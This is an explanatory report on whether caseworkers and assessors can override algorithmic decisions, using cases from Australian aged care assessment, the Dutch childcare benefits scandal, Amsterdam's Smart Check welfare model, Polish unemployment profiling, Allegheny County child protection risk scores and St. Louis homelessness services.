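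Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* reports that in June 2026 the government introduced rules giving people with motor neurone disease priority access to aged care. This is sensible, because the disease progresses faster than people move up the queue. Priority brings the money sooner but does not change the amount, so the woman in the example would still have a level 4 budget until her reassessment. People with other fast-moving illnesses, such as some cancers, also need help quickly, but the rules do not cover them.

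### Review requests and reports of wrong results

An older person who disagrees with the level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. If the assessment contains an error, a delegate can ask for a correction within 42 days of the decision.

Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests for review. Officials upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59% of those 224. Applicants withdrew 215 of the other requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Appeals over South Africa's distress grant, by contrast, almost always failed.

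The 59% does not measure how often the tool is wrong, since people with a strong case are more likely to apply and persist. It is unclear how reviewers reached a different result when the rules tie the level to the assessment. They may have corrected answers that were wrong or incomplete, in which case a review does not help someone whose answers are accurate but whose level is still too low. The high number of withdrawals is worrying if people gave up because they were too ill or tired to continue, but some may have got what they needed through a new assessment.

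Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers have a financial interest in the argument because they earn more when their clients have larger budgets, but that does not make the examples false. Hundreds of older people have also reported being downgraded, and assessors told Aged Care Insite that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement.

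Aged Care Guide reports that officials told a Senate hearing the algorithm had never been trialled before its launch. This is compatible with the 22,002 assessments from 2023, because that trial collected data for building the algorithm and could not show how the finished version would perform when its results decided people's funding.

### The Ombudsman's report of October 2026

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the tool in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) pointed out that the investigation at first covered the complaints, not the algorithm. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Human Rights Commissioner and the Age Discrimination Commissioner welcomed the investigation and stressed that people need human oversight, transparency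 and a way to have decisions reviewed.

The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result even if they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how their answers produced the result. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the findings.

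The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, on explaining automated decisions to the public and having an independent body audit them. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box".

A department official had written the opposite a year earlier, in an email of 19 October 2025 that is among the department's released papers. The official said that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official also acknowledged that the Aged Care Rules set out the first two parts of the calculation but not the equations for the third, the compounding factors. Both descriptions are partly right, because someone with all the equations could trace a result from start to finish, but an older person or her doctor had only part of the calculation.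 The department published more information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

The department defended the algorithm by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25 that had informed later changes. The later set is nearly ten times as large as the trial's, so it may have filled some of the gaps that Taylor Fry found. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier laws. A large dataset can help a department choose good weights, but it does not show whether the levels people now receive are enough to keep them safe at home.

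The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many were wrong. The finding of unreasonable administration therefore supports a power to correct mistakes, but it does not show how often officials would need to use it. Researchers could test this by having several experienced assessors examine the same sample of people without seeing the computed level, then comparing the assessors' decisions with the algorithm's results. They could also follow what happened to the people for whom the two differed most, such as those the assessors had placed two or more levels higher.

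### The argument for consistency

The government's main argument is that people with similar needs should get similar help wherever they live and whoever assesses them. The assessors work for many organisations, and some may be more generous than others. An assessor might also raise the level of someone whose family argues well, but not of someone with similar needs who has nobody to speak for them. The Ombudsman had already found this problem in Services Australia's interviews with job seekers.

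The government also argues that money is limited, so a higher level for one person can mean a longer wait for another. For example, A$10 million a year pays for 328 people at level 4. If assessors raised a quarter of them to level 5, the same money would pay for about 302 people, and 26 would have to wait. The government has added places, which shortens the queue but doesn't change anyone's level. Aged Care Insite reports 32,000 new places this financial year, on top of 83,000 in 2025-26.

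This argument justifies limits on overrides, but is a weaker reason to ban them. Two people whose recorded answers produce the same level may still differ in ways the questions do not capture. If the algorithm consistently underestimates a certain illness, people with that illness are treated alike but all get too little.

The programme also accepts some inconsistency already. People who moved over from the old system kept their former budgets, up to A$65,416 a year, while a newcomer with the same needs could be at level 7, with A$5,756 less. Cutting people's existing care would have been harsh, so this was reasonable, but it shows that the government is willing to give up some consistency to avoid harm.

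Banning overrides may not remove assessors' discretion. They still choose how to record an answer, and an assessor who thinks the result will be too low could describe a person's difficulties as slightly worse than they are. It is not known whether this happens, but it would be much harder to detect than an override with a written reason. It would also distort the data the department uses to improve the algorithm.

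Critics make weaker arguments too. An article in Aged Care Insite says that errors in the 11 clinical measures compound when the tool combines them, but combining imperfect measures can also make a result more accurate if their errors are unrelated and partly cancel out. The article is more convincing when it points out that no studies have tested how well these assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them. *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, argues that clinical assessors should make the funding decision again, but that would bring back the differences between assessors unless someone checked their decisions.

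The department already had the means to do this. It could have kept the override, counted how often each organisation used it, and had a second clinician check a sample of the reasons. Many overrides for the same illness would have suggested a fault in the algorithm, while many from a single organisation would have suggested that its assessors were too generous. The department lost this information about the eight funding levels when it limited overrides to a few kinds of care.

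### Proposals to restore the override

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock sponsored it, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill then stalled, and the government moved to shut down debate on it.

A parliamentary committee took up the issue in late November. According to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026), it recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review how much older people pay towards their care. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that, in its interim report, the Senate committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care and called for an immediate change in the law.

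The main proposals differ in who could change a result and on what grounds.

| Proposal | Who could act, and when | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill | A qualified assessor who believes the tool has set a person's needs or priority too low | Passed the Senate; stalled since |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | An assessment delegate, if the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | The department has "noted" it |
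| Government's review route | For exceptional circumstances only | Expected in January 2027 |

The bill would let the person who has met the claimant change the result, but only to raise a level that is too low. This would protect people from being left without enough care, but it would steadily raise costs because nobody could correct a level that was too high. The Ombudsman's version would give the power to the delegate, who could compare cases and keep decisions consistent. A delegate who had not met the woman with motor neurone disease would depend on what the assessor wrote about her, so the assessor would need a clear way to say that the level was wrong and why.

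The government's route is the narrowest. It could help someone whose combination of illnesses is new to the algorithm. It is less suited to a fault that affects many people in the same way, because their circumstances would not be exceptional. An independent review of the funding and priority algorithms could find such a fault, and the government expects to publish the review's report in the first half of 2027. By the time the government's route opens, assessors will have been unable to change a home care level for 14 months, which is a large part of the time many people live after a diagnosis of motor neurone disease.

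## Dutch benefit checks: what reviewers are told about a flagged case

Australia's aged care assessors meet the claimant but may not change the result. Dutch tax officials who reviewed childcare benefits could decide a case themselves, but nobody told them why the computer had flagged it. Amsterdam later built a welfare model called Smart Check that gave staff the reasons for each flag. The city dropped it after a live trial in 2023.

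### How the tax authority scored applications

The Dutch state reimburses part of what working or studying parents pay for childcare, from 33.3% for high incomes to 96% for low ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax authority pays the money in advance, calculates the exact entitlement afterwards, and reclaims any excess. A parent who underestimates her income can build up a large debt without doing anything dishonest.

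In April 2013 the authority began using a risk model to catch such mistakes early and to prevent abuse. It covered childcare and rent benefits. The finance ministry explained the process to parliament in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021):

1. Staff gave the model thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect.
2. The model found traits that were more common among the incorrect ones, such as a long distance between home and nursery, and gave each a weight.
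3. Every month, before payments went out, it gave each pending application or change a score between 0 and 1.
4. The highest-scoring cases went to officials, who received as many as they had time to review.

The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. An employee cited in an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority said that officials received the top 100 each month (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*). That cannot describe the whole programme, because officials reviewed about 79,000 people whom the model had selected between 2014 and 2019, or roughly 1,100 a month across the two benefits (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022).

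Until October 2018, the childcare model also included an indicator for whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled this unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the finance minister. The 2022 letter disclosed a related indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, which staff had included to show how long someone had been in the country.

The highest scores went disproportionately to people with family incomes under €20,000, no partner and several children in childcare. A separation can change both income and partner status. Suppose a couple earning €45,000 splits up, and the mother keeps the children on €19,000. She reports the change and claims the higher reimbursement that her lower income allows. The model's data now show a single parent on a low income. Those traits alone would not put her at the top of the list, but the separation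 that entitled her to more money could also raise her score.

If the model selected her, she would keep receiving the old amount but would have to wait for the increase. New applicants waited from one to several months for their first payment.

### What the officials knew

The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that the officials who reviewed flagged applications knew neither the score nor the reason for the review. They checked each application against the legal requirements and could phone the parent, ask for documents by letter, or invite the parent to an office.

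Hiding the score may have kept officials from deferring to it, as people tend to do with a computer's result. But the officials still knew that the system had selected the case, which could itself make them suspicious. They did not know the reason, so they could not tell the parent what was in doubt. If a mother had chosen a distant nursery because it was next to her sister's house, an official who did not know that the distance had raised her score would have had no reason to ask about it.

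Amnesty International reports that parents who tried to find out what was wrong or missing often got no answer. They had to prove their entitlement without knowing which part of it the authority doubted.

Other teams did get the scores. The ministry's 2022 letter says that the tax authority used them in fraud investigations, address checks and inquiries into terrorist financing. Four months earlier the ministry had told parliament that the authority's fraud investigations did not use the model.

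### From a small error to full repayment

Officials made the final decision, but until the end of 2019 they applied the law strictly. An official could stop the benefit and reclaim what the parent had already received if a document was missing, the childcare contract lacked a signature, or the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution.

Suppose a mother on a low income has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. The state pays 96%, or €11,520, and she owes the nursery €480 but pays only €400. An official could reclaim the whole €11,520, which is 144 times her €80 shortfall. A high-income family with the same bill and shortfall would have to repay about €4,000.

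The official could also label her a fraudster, however small the error. If someone with that label owed more than €3,000, the tax authority assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let them repay in instalments. It used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of payment plan requests faster. So an €80 shortfall could leave this mother with an immediate bill for more than half a year's income.

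Some parents had made no mistakes. The Ministerie van Financiën admitted that the authority had lost evidence or recorded it badly, and then wrongly cut the parents' benefits. The authority also had a financial reason to be severe, because it had to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods.

A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government fell the following month. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation, according to Amnesty International. Some families had lost their homes because they could not pay the rent or mortgage.

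The model was only one cause of the scandal. An official who knew why it had selected the mother's file would still have found the €80 shortfall, and the strict reading of the law allowed officials to demand full repayment. She needed an official who could see why her file had been selected and could also choose a proportionate response.

The ministry tried to correct the lack of reasons with a successor model, which it tested on 500 rent benefit applications in 2021. It used fixed warning signs, such as a rent figure that changed three times in quick succession. The official knew which sign had triggered the review and told the applicant. That could lead to useful help, because someone who keeps changing the figure may not know which rent to enter.

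### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to check applications for social assistance, the benefit for people without enough income to live on. Caseworkers were passing doubtful applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, a city adviser told reporters for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted fewer, better-chosen investigations. It also wanted to avoid overpaying people who would then fall into debt when they had to repay the money, according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

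The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 traits, including previous benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. Rotterdam, by contrast, had ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine". In its basic form, this type of model learns a separate contribution for each trait and adds them together, so a person can see what raised or lowered a score. A standard formula then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

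Score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total))

Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, which corresponds to a total of about 0.24.

Suppose a man loses his job and then his flat. He stays with two friends in turn and borrows €1,500 from his brother. The contributions below are invented.

| Part of the score | Contribution | What the record contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.40 | | |
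| Previous benefits | +0.10 | A claim four years ago | Why he needed it |
| Addresses | +0.50 | Three addresses | He lost his flat |
| Assets | +0.15 | €1,500 in the bank | He has to repay it |
| The other 12 traits | 0.00 | Nothing unusual | The reason he lost his job |
| Total | 0.35 | Score: 0.59 | |

The model flags the man mainly because of his addresses. If the addresses had added nothing to his score, it would have been 0.46 and he would have avoided the investigation. A caseworker who sees this breakdown knows to ask why he moved and where the money came from, but only the man can answer. If he lost his job because of an illness, nothing in the breakdown would prompt the caseworker to ask about it.

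According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the plan required one employee to check whether a flagged application really needed an investigation, a second to investigate, and a third to make the decision. The model showed which data led to each flag, and the city provided training and work instructions to discourage staff from trusting the model too much.

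### The bias tests

Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
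| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged anyway | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The city wanted wrongly flagged applicants to make up the same share of each group, so that needless investigations would burden the groups equally. That share was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants, but a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. If two groups differ in how often they need investigating, equalizing one of these measures will usually make the other less equal.

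The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they instead wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had needed an investigation and more to those who had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. The difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared, and the city's tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

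These results might not hold in practice, because more than half of the cases in the training data had needed an investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Suppose the original model had the error rates in the table for Dutch applicants, but only 7 in every 100 applicants needed investigating. It would correctly flag about 3 of those 7 and wrongly flag about 24 of the other 93. Almost nine in ten flags would be wrong, compared with four in ten in the test.

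### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model between spring and late summer 2023. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants fared worse than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the correction had put full-time parents, a group the city had not checked, at a greater disadvantage.

The two accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding cases that needed investigating. The city's final evaluation, as summarised on its research platform openresearch.amsterdam, found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives.

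Both could be partly right if the city meant the share of flags that were wrong. If caseworkers flag 100 people and 55 flags are wrong, and the model flags 150 and 78 are wrong, the share falls from 55% to 52%, but 23 more people face a needless investigation. The number of needless investigations matters more to applicants, and the city had promised to reduce it. Lighthouse Reports thought a higher threshold could easily have solved this problem, but that the new bias was harder to explain.

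Chance may account for some of the bias. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 120 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 146 women wrongly flagged. That gap of 26 people is too small to rule out chance by the usual statistical standard. In its evaluation, the city called its bias analysis inconclusive.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

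Stopping was reasonable, since more testing would have exposed more applicants to possible discrimination for no clear gain. But the city still needs to check for errors across groups, because it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

Concern about profiling has continued since the project ended. NL Times (2026) reported that in May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

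### Five kinds of information for a reviewer

Smart Check gave staff much more than the childcare model did, but neither system gave them everything they needed to judge a flag.

| Information | Childcare model | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the flag | None, and no score | The data that led to the flag |
| Date and source of each record | Officials could look up a parent's data, but not which items had raised the score | The city documented the sources; its description of the process mentions no dates |
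| Known error rates | Not part of the review the ministry described | The city measured them, but did not include them in its description of the review |
| What the model cannot see | No list | The city documented the data used, so staff could work out what was missing |
| The claimant's own account | By phone, letter or visit, but parents often did not know what to explain | During an investigation, when staff could ask about the data behind the flag |

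Dates on records let a reviewer spot outdated information, such as an income figure from before the applicant lost her job. Reviewers can use error rates to decide how much weight to give a flag, but the rates have to come from live cases. Rates for each nationality could do harm by encouraging staff to treat Dutch applicants more leniently. Knowing how often each reason for a flag produces false alarms would be more useful. If most people flagged for having several addresses turn out to have lost their homes, a caseworker should ask about housing before starting an investigation.

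The claimant's account is most useful when the claimant can also see the file. In a dissertation on Dutch welfare, Kersing (2026) quotes a recipient called Ceylan, who wants people to be able to see everything the municipality holds on them, including notifications and notes. A parent who could see that the tax authority had no signed contract on file could have sent another copy. Full access might help a few dishonest applicants adjust their stories, but a reviewer can still ask for proof.

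### Whether explanations made reviewers better

Smart Check's supporters hoped that clear reasons, training and several layers of human review would lead to better decisions. The pilot gives little support for this, since it produced more investigations and hardly any improvement in finding the right cases. But it can't show whether the explanations helped, because the city changed how it selected cases and what it told staff at the same time. To separate the two effects, the city would have needed to give some caseworkers flags with reasons and others the same flags without them, then compare their decisions.

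The wrong flags show that staff did not simply accept the model's recommendations, because the city could count a flag as wrong only if someone had examined the application and disagreed. It is unclear whether the explanations helped staff to disagree or whether staff would have reached the same view from the documents alone.

The evidence that openness helped people outside the review is stronger. The city presented the planned variables to its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to using age, among other things, and the developers removed it. Council members still opposed the whole project, arguing that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Reporters later used the disclosed model to score an imaginary applicant.

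Only a count across many applications could show that the model wrongly flagged women more often. If the explanation of one woman's score said that her assets and addresses had raised it, a caseworker might have found both reasons sensible. The city needed someone to make that count and someone with the power to stop the model, and it had both during the pilot.

Explanations also don't help people the model doesn't flag. Smart Check used data on addresses, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, so an applicant who had just become seriously ill could receive a low score and an accurate explanation for it. Her application would go to the ordinary income department, where a caseworker would learn about the illness only if the applicant mentioned it or the caseworker asked.

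## How caseworkers use the power to override: Poland, Pennsylvania and American homelessness services

Australia's aged care assessors may not change a home care level. From 2014 to 2019, counsellors at Polish job centres could change a computer's result using a function in the software, but early figures show that they changed only about one in 170. Child protection workers in Pennsylvania were more willing to disagree with a risk score, particularly when it was wrong. Permission alone does not lead people to override a computer, and the number of overrides does not show whether the overrides were correct.

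### Poland's three profiles

When Poland's labour ministry began designing its system in 2012, the country had more than two million registered unemployed people and few places in training or subsidised jobs. From 2014, software sorted everyone who registered into one of three "profiles of assistance". The shares in the table come from Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*.

| Profile | How the ministry saw the person | Share of the unemployed | Help the person could apply for |
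|---|---|---|---|
| I | Close to finding work | 2% | Job placement and some extras, such as money to start a business |
| II | Needs support | 65% | The widest range, including training and subsidised jobs |
| III | Far from finding work | 33% | Special programmes and outsourced services, which few offices ran |

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how the software reached a result. It answered eight of its 24 questions from existing records, such as the person's age, disability and time out of work. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and chose answers from a list. The ministry advised counsellors to hide this list from the unemployed person. Each answer scored 0 to 8 points, with more for people who seemed harder to employ. The software added up the points under two headings, distance from the labour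 market and readiness to work, then applied weights and compared the totals with fixed cutoffs.

The ministry had set the formula to place 20% of unemployed people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. It later changed the targets to 15%, 70% and 15%, and expected this to affect more than one in ten unemployed people. Someone could therefore move to a different profile without any change in their life. The ministry had not tested whether the profiles matched people's needs or their chances of finding work, so counsellors, who accepted nearly every result, had no evidence that the results were accurate.

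### Why Polish counsellors rarely changed a profile

In the early figures, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. At the average caseload of 234 people in 2014, that is one or two changes per counsellor. The share of changed profiles later rose but stayed below 4%.

One reason counsellors accepted the computer's profile was that changing it meant typing a justification. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. An eight-minute justification would have taken as long as two four-minute interviews.

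The software recorded every change to a profile and warned staff that it did so, and the ministry could examine the reasons. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. A counsellor who accepted a wrong profile ran much less risk, because the computer had produced it.

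The official guidance was also unhelpful. Training materials told counsellors they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not match "his answers", which treated the override mainly as a defence against people who might be gaming the questions. Counsellors could read the instruction more generously, but it did not tell them to look for a recent illness or a family crisis.

Many staff were dissatisfied with the profiling tool despite the low override rate. In a government evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) gives the 44% as a share of staff rather than offices, but either way, doubts about the tool were far more common than overrides. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) also found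 that frontline staff criticised the algorithm but were reluctant to overrule it.

Research on human oversight has often focused on the limits of people's judgement, such as their tendency to trust a machine too much. *How Context Matters*, which also examines the Polish system, attributes the quality of oversight to four other factors: policy, the organisation, staff's professionalism and the technology. The Polish evidence supports this wider view, because a counsellor who could see that a profile was wrong still had good reasons to leave it unchanged.

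### Decisions hidden in the data

Polish counsellors could also influence the result by choosing how to record an answer, which the override figures do not include. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work and offered 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that counsellors had three ways of dealing with the fact that homelessness was not on the list of answers. Some picked the nearest available answer, so the system might record a homeless man as facing "too much competition". Others looked for a further problem that was on the list, such as poor health. At one office, a counsellor described making sure a homeless person ended up in profile III regardless of the score.

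Conditional answers gave counsellors more discretion. If a woman said she would commute three hours a day, but only for a good wage, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as willingness to commute. The woman could not see which box the counsellor had ticked or appeal against the profile.

This hidden discretion could help unemployed people, and Niklas reports that some staff adjusted profiles to suit what the person wanted. Others treated the computer's result as final or as one part of a wider assessment. The discretion could also shut someone out of training with no record that a staff member had made the decision.

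Once someone was in profile III, a change in their life could easily go unnoticed. At one office, people in this group might see a counsellor only twice a year. If a man could not work because he was caring for his dying father, and his father died a week after his March appointment, the counsellor might not ask about his situation again until September. Until then, the office's records would still show him as caring for his father.

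Managers also had an incentive to favour people who were likely to find jobs anyway, because offices with better employment results received extra money for staff bonuses. One manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that staff had to "pick raisins", meaning the most promising clients. The law allowed people in profile I to receive help meant for profile II in exceptional cases, and this manager encouraged staff to use the exception for motivated clients. Staff in that office used their discretion, but not necessarily to help the people in most difficulty.

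### The end of Polish profiling

Pressure from outside the job centres ended the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won a court case that forced the ministry to disclose the scoring rules. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found profiling ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III.

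The Human Rights Commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against it in 2018. The Tribunal ruled on the fairly formal ground that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to a minister. The government abolished profiling in 2019. The ruling protected people's data rights but did not settle what time, guidance or protection a counsellor would need to correct a profile.

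### Allegheny County: a risk score for child protection

The best-known research on how public officials use overrides comes from child protection, a very different field from welfare benefits. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline workers decide whether the county should investigate reports that a child may be at risk. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For some of the highest scores, a worker who decides against an investigation needs a supervisor's approval.

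For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the data behind the score, so workers were shown wrong results. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A case for humans-in-the-loop*, recalculated the scores and used the fault to compare what workers did when the displayed score was right and when it was wrong.

Researchers found that the tool influenced workers, whose decisions changed after the county introduced it. But workers were less likely to follow the score when it misstated the risk, even when disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. They could do this without knowing about the fault because they had other information, including what the caller said and the family's history in county records.

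This is good but limited evidence that people can catch a computer's mistakes. The researchers treated the recalculated score as correct, but even a correctly calculated score predicts what the authorities will do, and only indirectly whether a child will be harmed. Workers may also find a missing record easier to notice than a model that consistently misjudges one type of family. The study shows that they resisted the errors to some degree, but it doesn't show that they caught every one.

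Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How child welfare workers reduce racial disparities in algorithmic decisions*, examined four years of decisions in the county and interviewed workers. They estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children selected for investigation would have been 20 percentage points if the algorithm had decided alone, compared with the actual gap of 9 points when workers made the decisions. Workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses.

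The county objected that the comparison was hypothetical, because it had never let the algorithm decide by itself. That is true, but the comparison still shows that workers narrowed the racial gap. They left almost half of it in place. It is harder to say whether their decisions were better, because the study's results on accuracy were less clear than those on the gap. A smaller gap could mean that workers spared Black families needless investigations, or that they missed some children in danger.

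A randomised trial can separate the effect of seeing a score from other changes in an agency. Grimon and Mills ran one in Colorado, rather than Allegheny, and describe it in *Better Together?* (2025). The trial randomised whether the workers discussing a report could see the algorithm's score. When they could, the children involved later had fewer hospital visits for injuries, but not because workers simply followed the score. One explanation is that the score summarised the family's records and left workers freer to concentrate on the new allegation.

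The trial tested access to a score, not the power to override it, so it cannot show how much the workers' disagreements with the score contributed to the effect. Hospital visits capture only the more serious injuries, and such visits are few, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Hearing from people directly is valuable in welfare agencies too, where caseworkers interview them much as hotline workers talk to callers. But an override has different consequences in the two settings. In child protection it can bring investigators into a family's home or leave a child without protection, while in a benefits office it usually decides whether a household gets money. It would be wrong to assume that one group is as accurate as the other.

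*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura et al., 2026) cites research in which child welfare workers dealt with faulty results by overriding them or by changing the information they entered. Polish counsellors did the same, and the limits on overrides in Australian home care may encourage workers there to change the information they enter too.

### Homelessness services: saving an override for later

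In Poland, overriding a decision took staff time and exposed staff to criticism. If the service is scarce, an override can also leave another family without a place. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, use a mathematical model to work out when a caseworker should use an override and when to save it.

In each period of the model, two households need one available place, and the official rule gives it to the worse-off household. The caseworker can see how much each would benefit and may override the rule if the other household would benefit more. The gain from an override is the difference between the two benefits. But the caseworker has a limited number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods.

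The best strategy is to override only if the gain is at least as large as a threshold:

Threshold = value of the remaining periods with all remaining overrides − value with one fewer

The threshold is the later benefit the caseworker gives up by using an override now. It is lower when the caseworker has more overrides left. In the last period it is zero, so the caseworker should use any override that does some good.

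#### A two-week example

Suppose a caseworker has one override for two weeks, and measures gains in extra months of stable housing. (These numbers are invented.) Each week there is a 50% chance that the official rule already gives the best result, a 25% chance that an override would gain 2 months, and a 25% chance that it would gain 10. The expected gain from keeping the override for the second week is:

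(50% × 0) + (25% × 2) + (25% × 10) = 3 months

In the first week she should therefore use her override for a gain of 10 months but not for a gain of 2. In the second week she should use it for either. This strategy gains 4.75 months on average, compared with 4.5 if she uses the override at the first opportunity.

The table shows what happens in the first week if the possible gains are different but equally likely.

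| Possible gains | Threshold | Smaller gain | Larger gain | Chance that she overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 7 months | 3 months | Override | Override | 50% |
| 2 or 10 months | 3 months | Save it | Override | 25% |
| 20 or 100 months | 30 months | Save it | Override | 25% |

The first two rows have the same average gain, but the caseworker is more patient in the second because she may soon meet a family that would benefit much more. In the third row, all the gains and the threshold are ten times larger, so she makes the same choices as in the second. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, in general, the best rate of overriding depends on how unevenly the gains are spread, not on their size.

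Offices with different override rates could therefore both be making the best use of a limited number of overrides. One that rarely overrides may be saving its effort for emergencies, while one that overrides often may meet many cases of similar importance. However, the model assumes that caseworkers know exactly how much each household would gain, which is unlikely when a family arrives in the middle of a crisis.

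The model also rests on the assumption that helping the household that benefits most is an improvement. That can be reasonable, but it is a value judgment. The Polish manager who gave training places to the most promising clients could have offered the same justification, and the people in profile III would have been worse off.

#### What the St. Louis records show

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and uses more resources. They used their professional judgement, without algorithmic recommendations.

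The researchers therefore had to reconstruct the default. They trained a small decision tree, a set of branching yes-or-no rules, to predict placements from 34 household traits, and counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction. Some of these "overrides" may be cases where the tree got the default wrong, although the main results were similar with larger and smaller trees.

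Caseworkers responded to the available space in the system. The table shows how the odds changed after a week with departures one standard deviation higher than usual.

| More people than usual had left | Upgrade from shelter to transitional housing | Downgrade from transitional housing to shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Transitional housing | 10% higher odds (weak evidence) | 19% lower odds |
| Emergency shelter | 16% lower odds | 16% higher odds |

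So a family with the same needs could be placed differently depending on who had moved out the week before. This fits the model, in which more space lowers the threshold. It also fits the simpler idea that people give out more of something when they have more of it, and Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot separate the two explanations.

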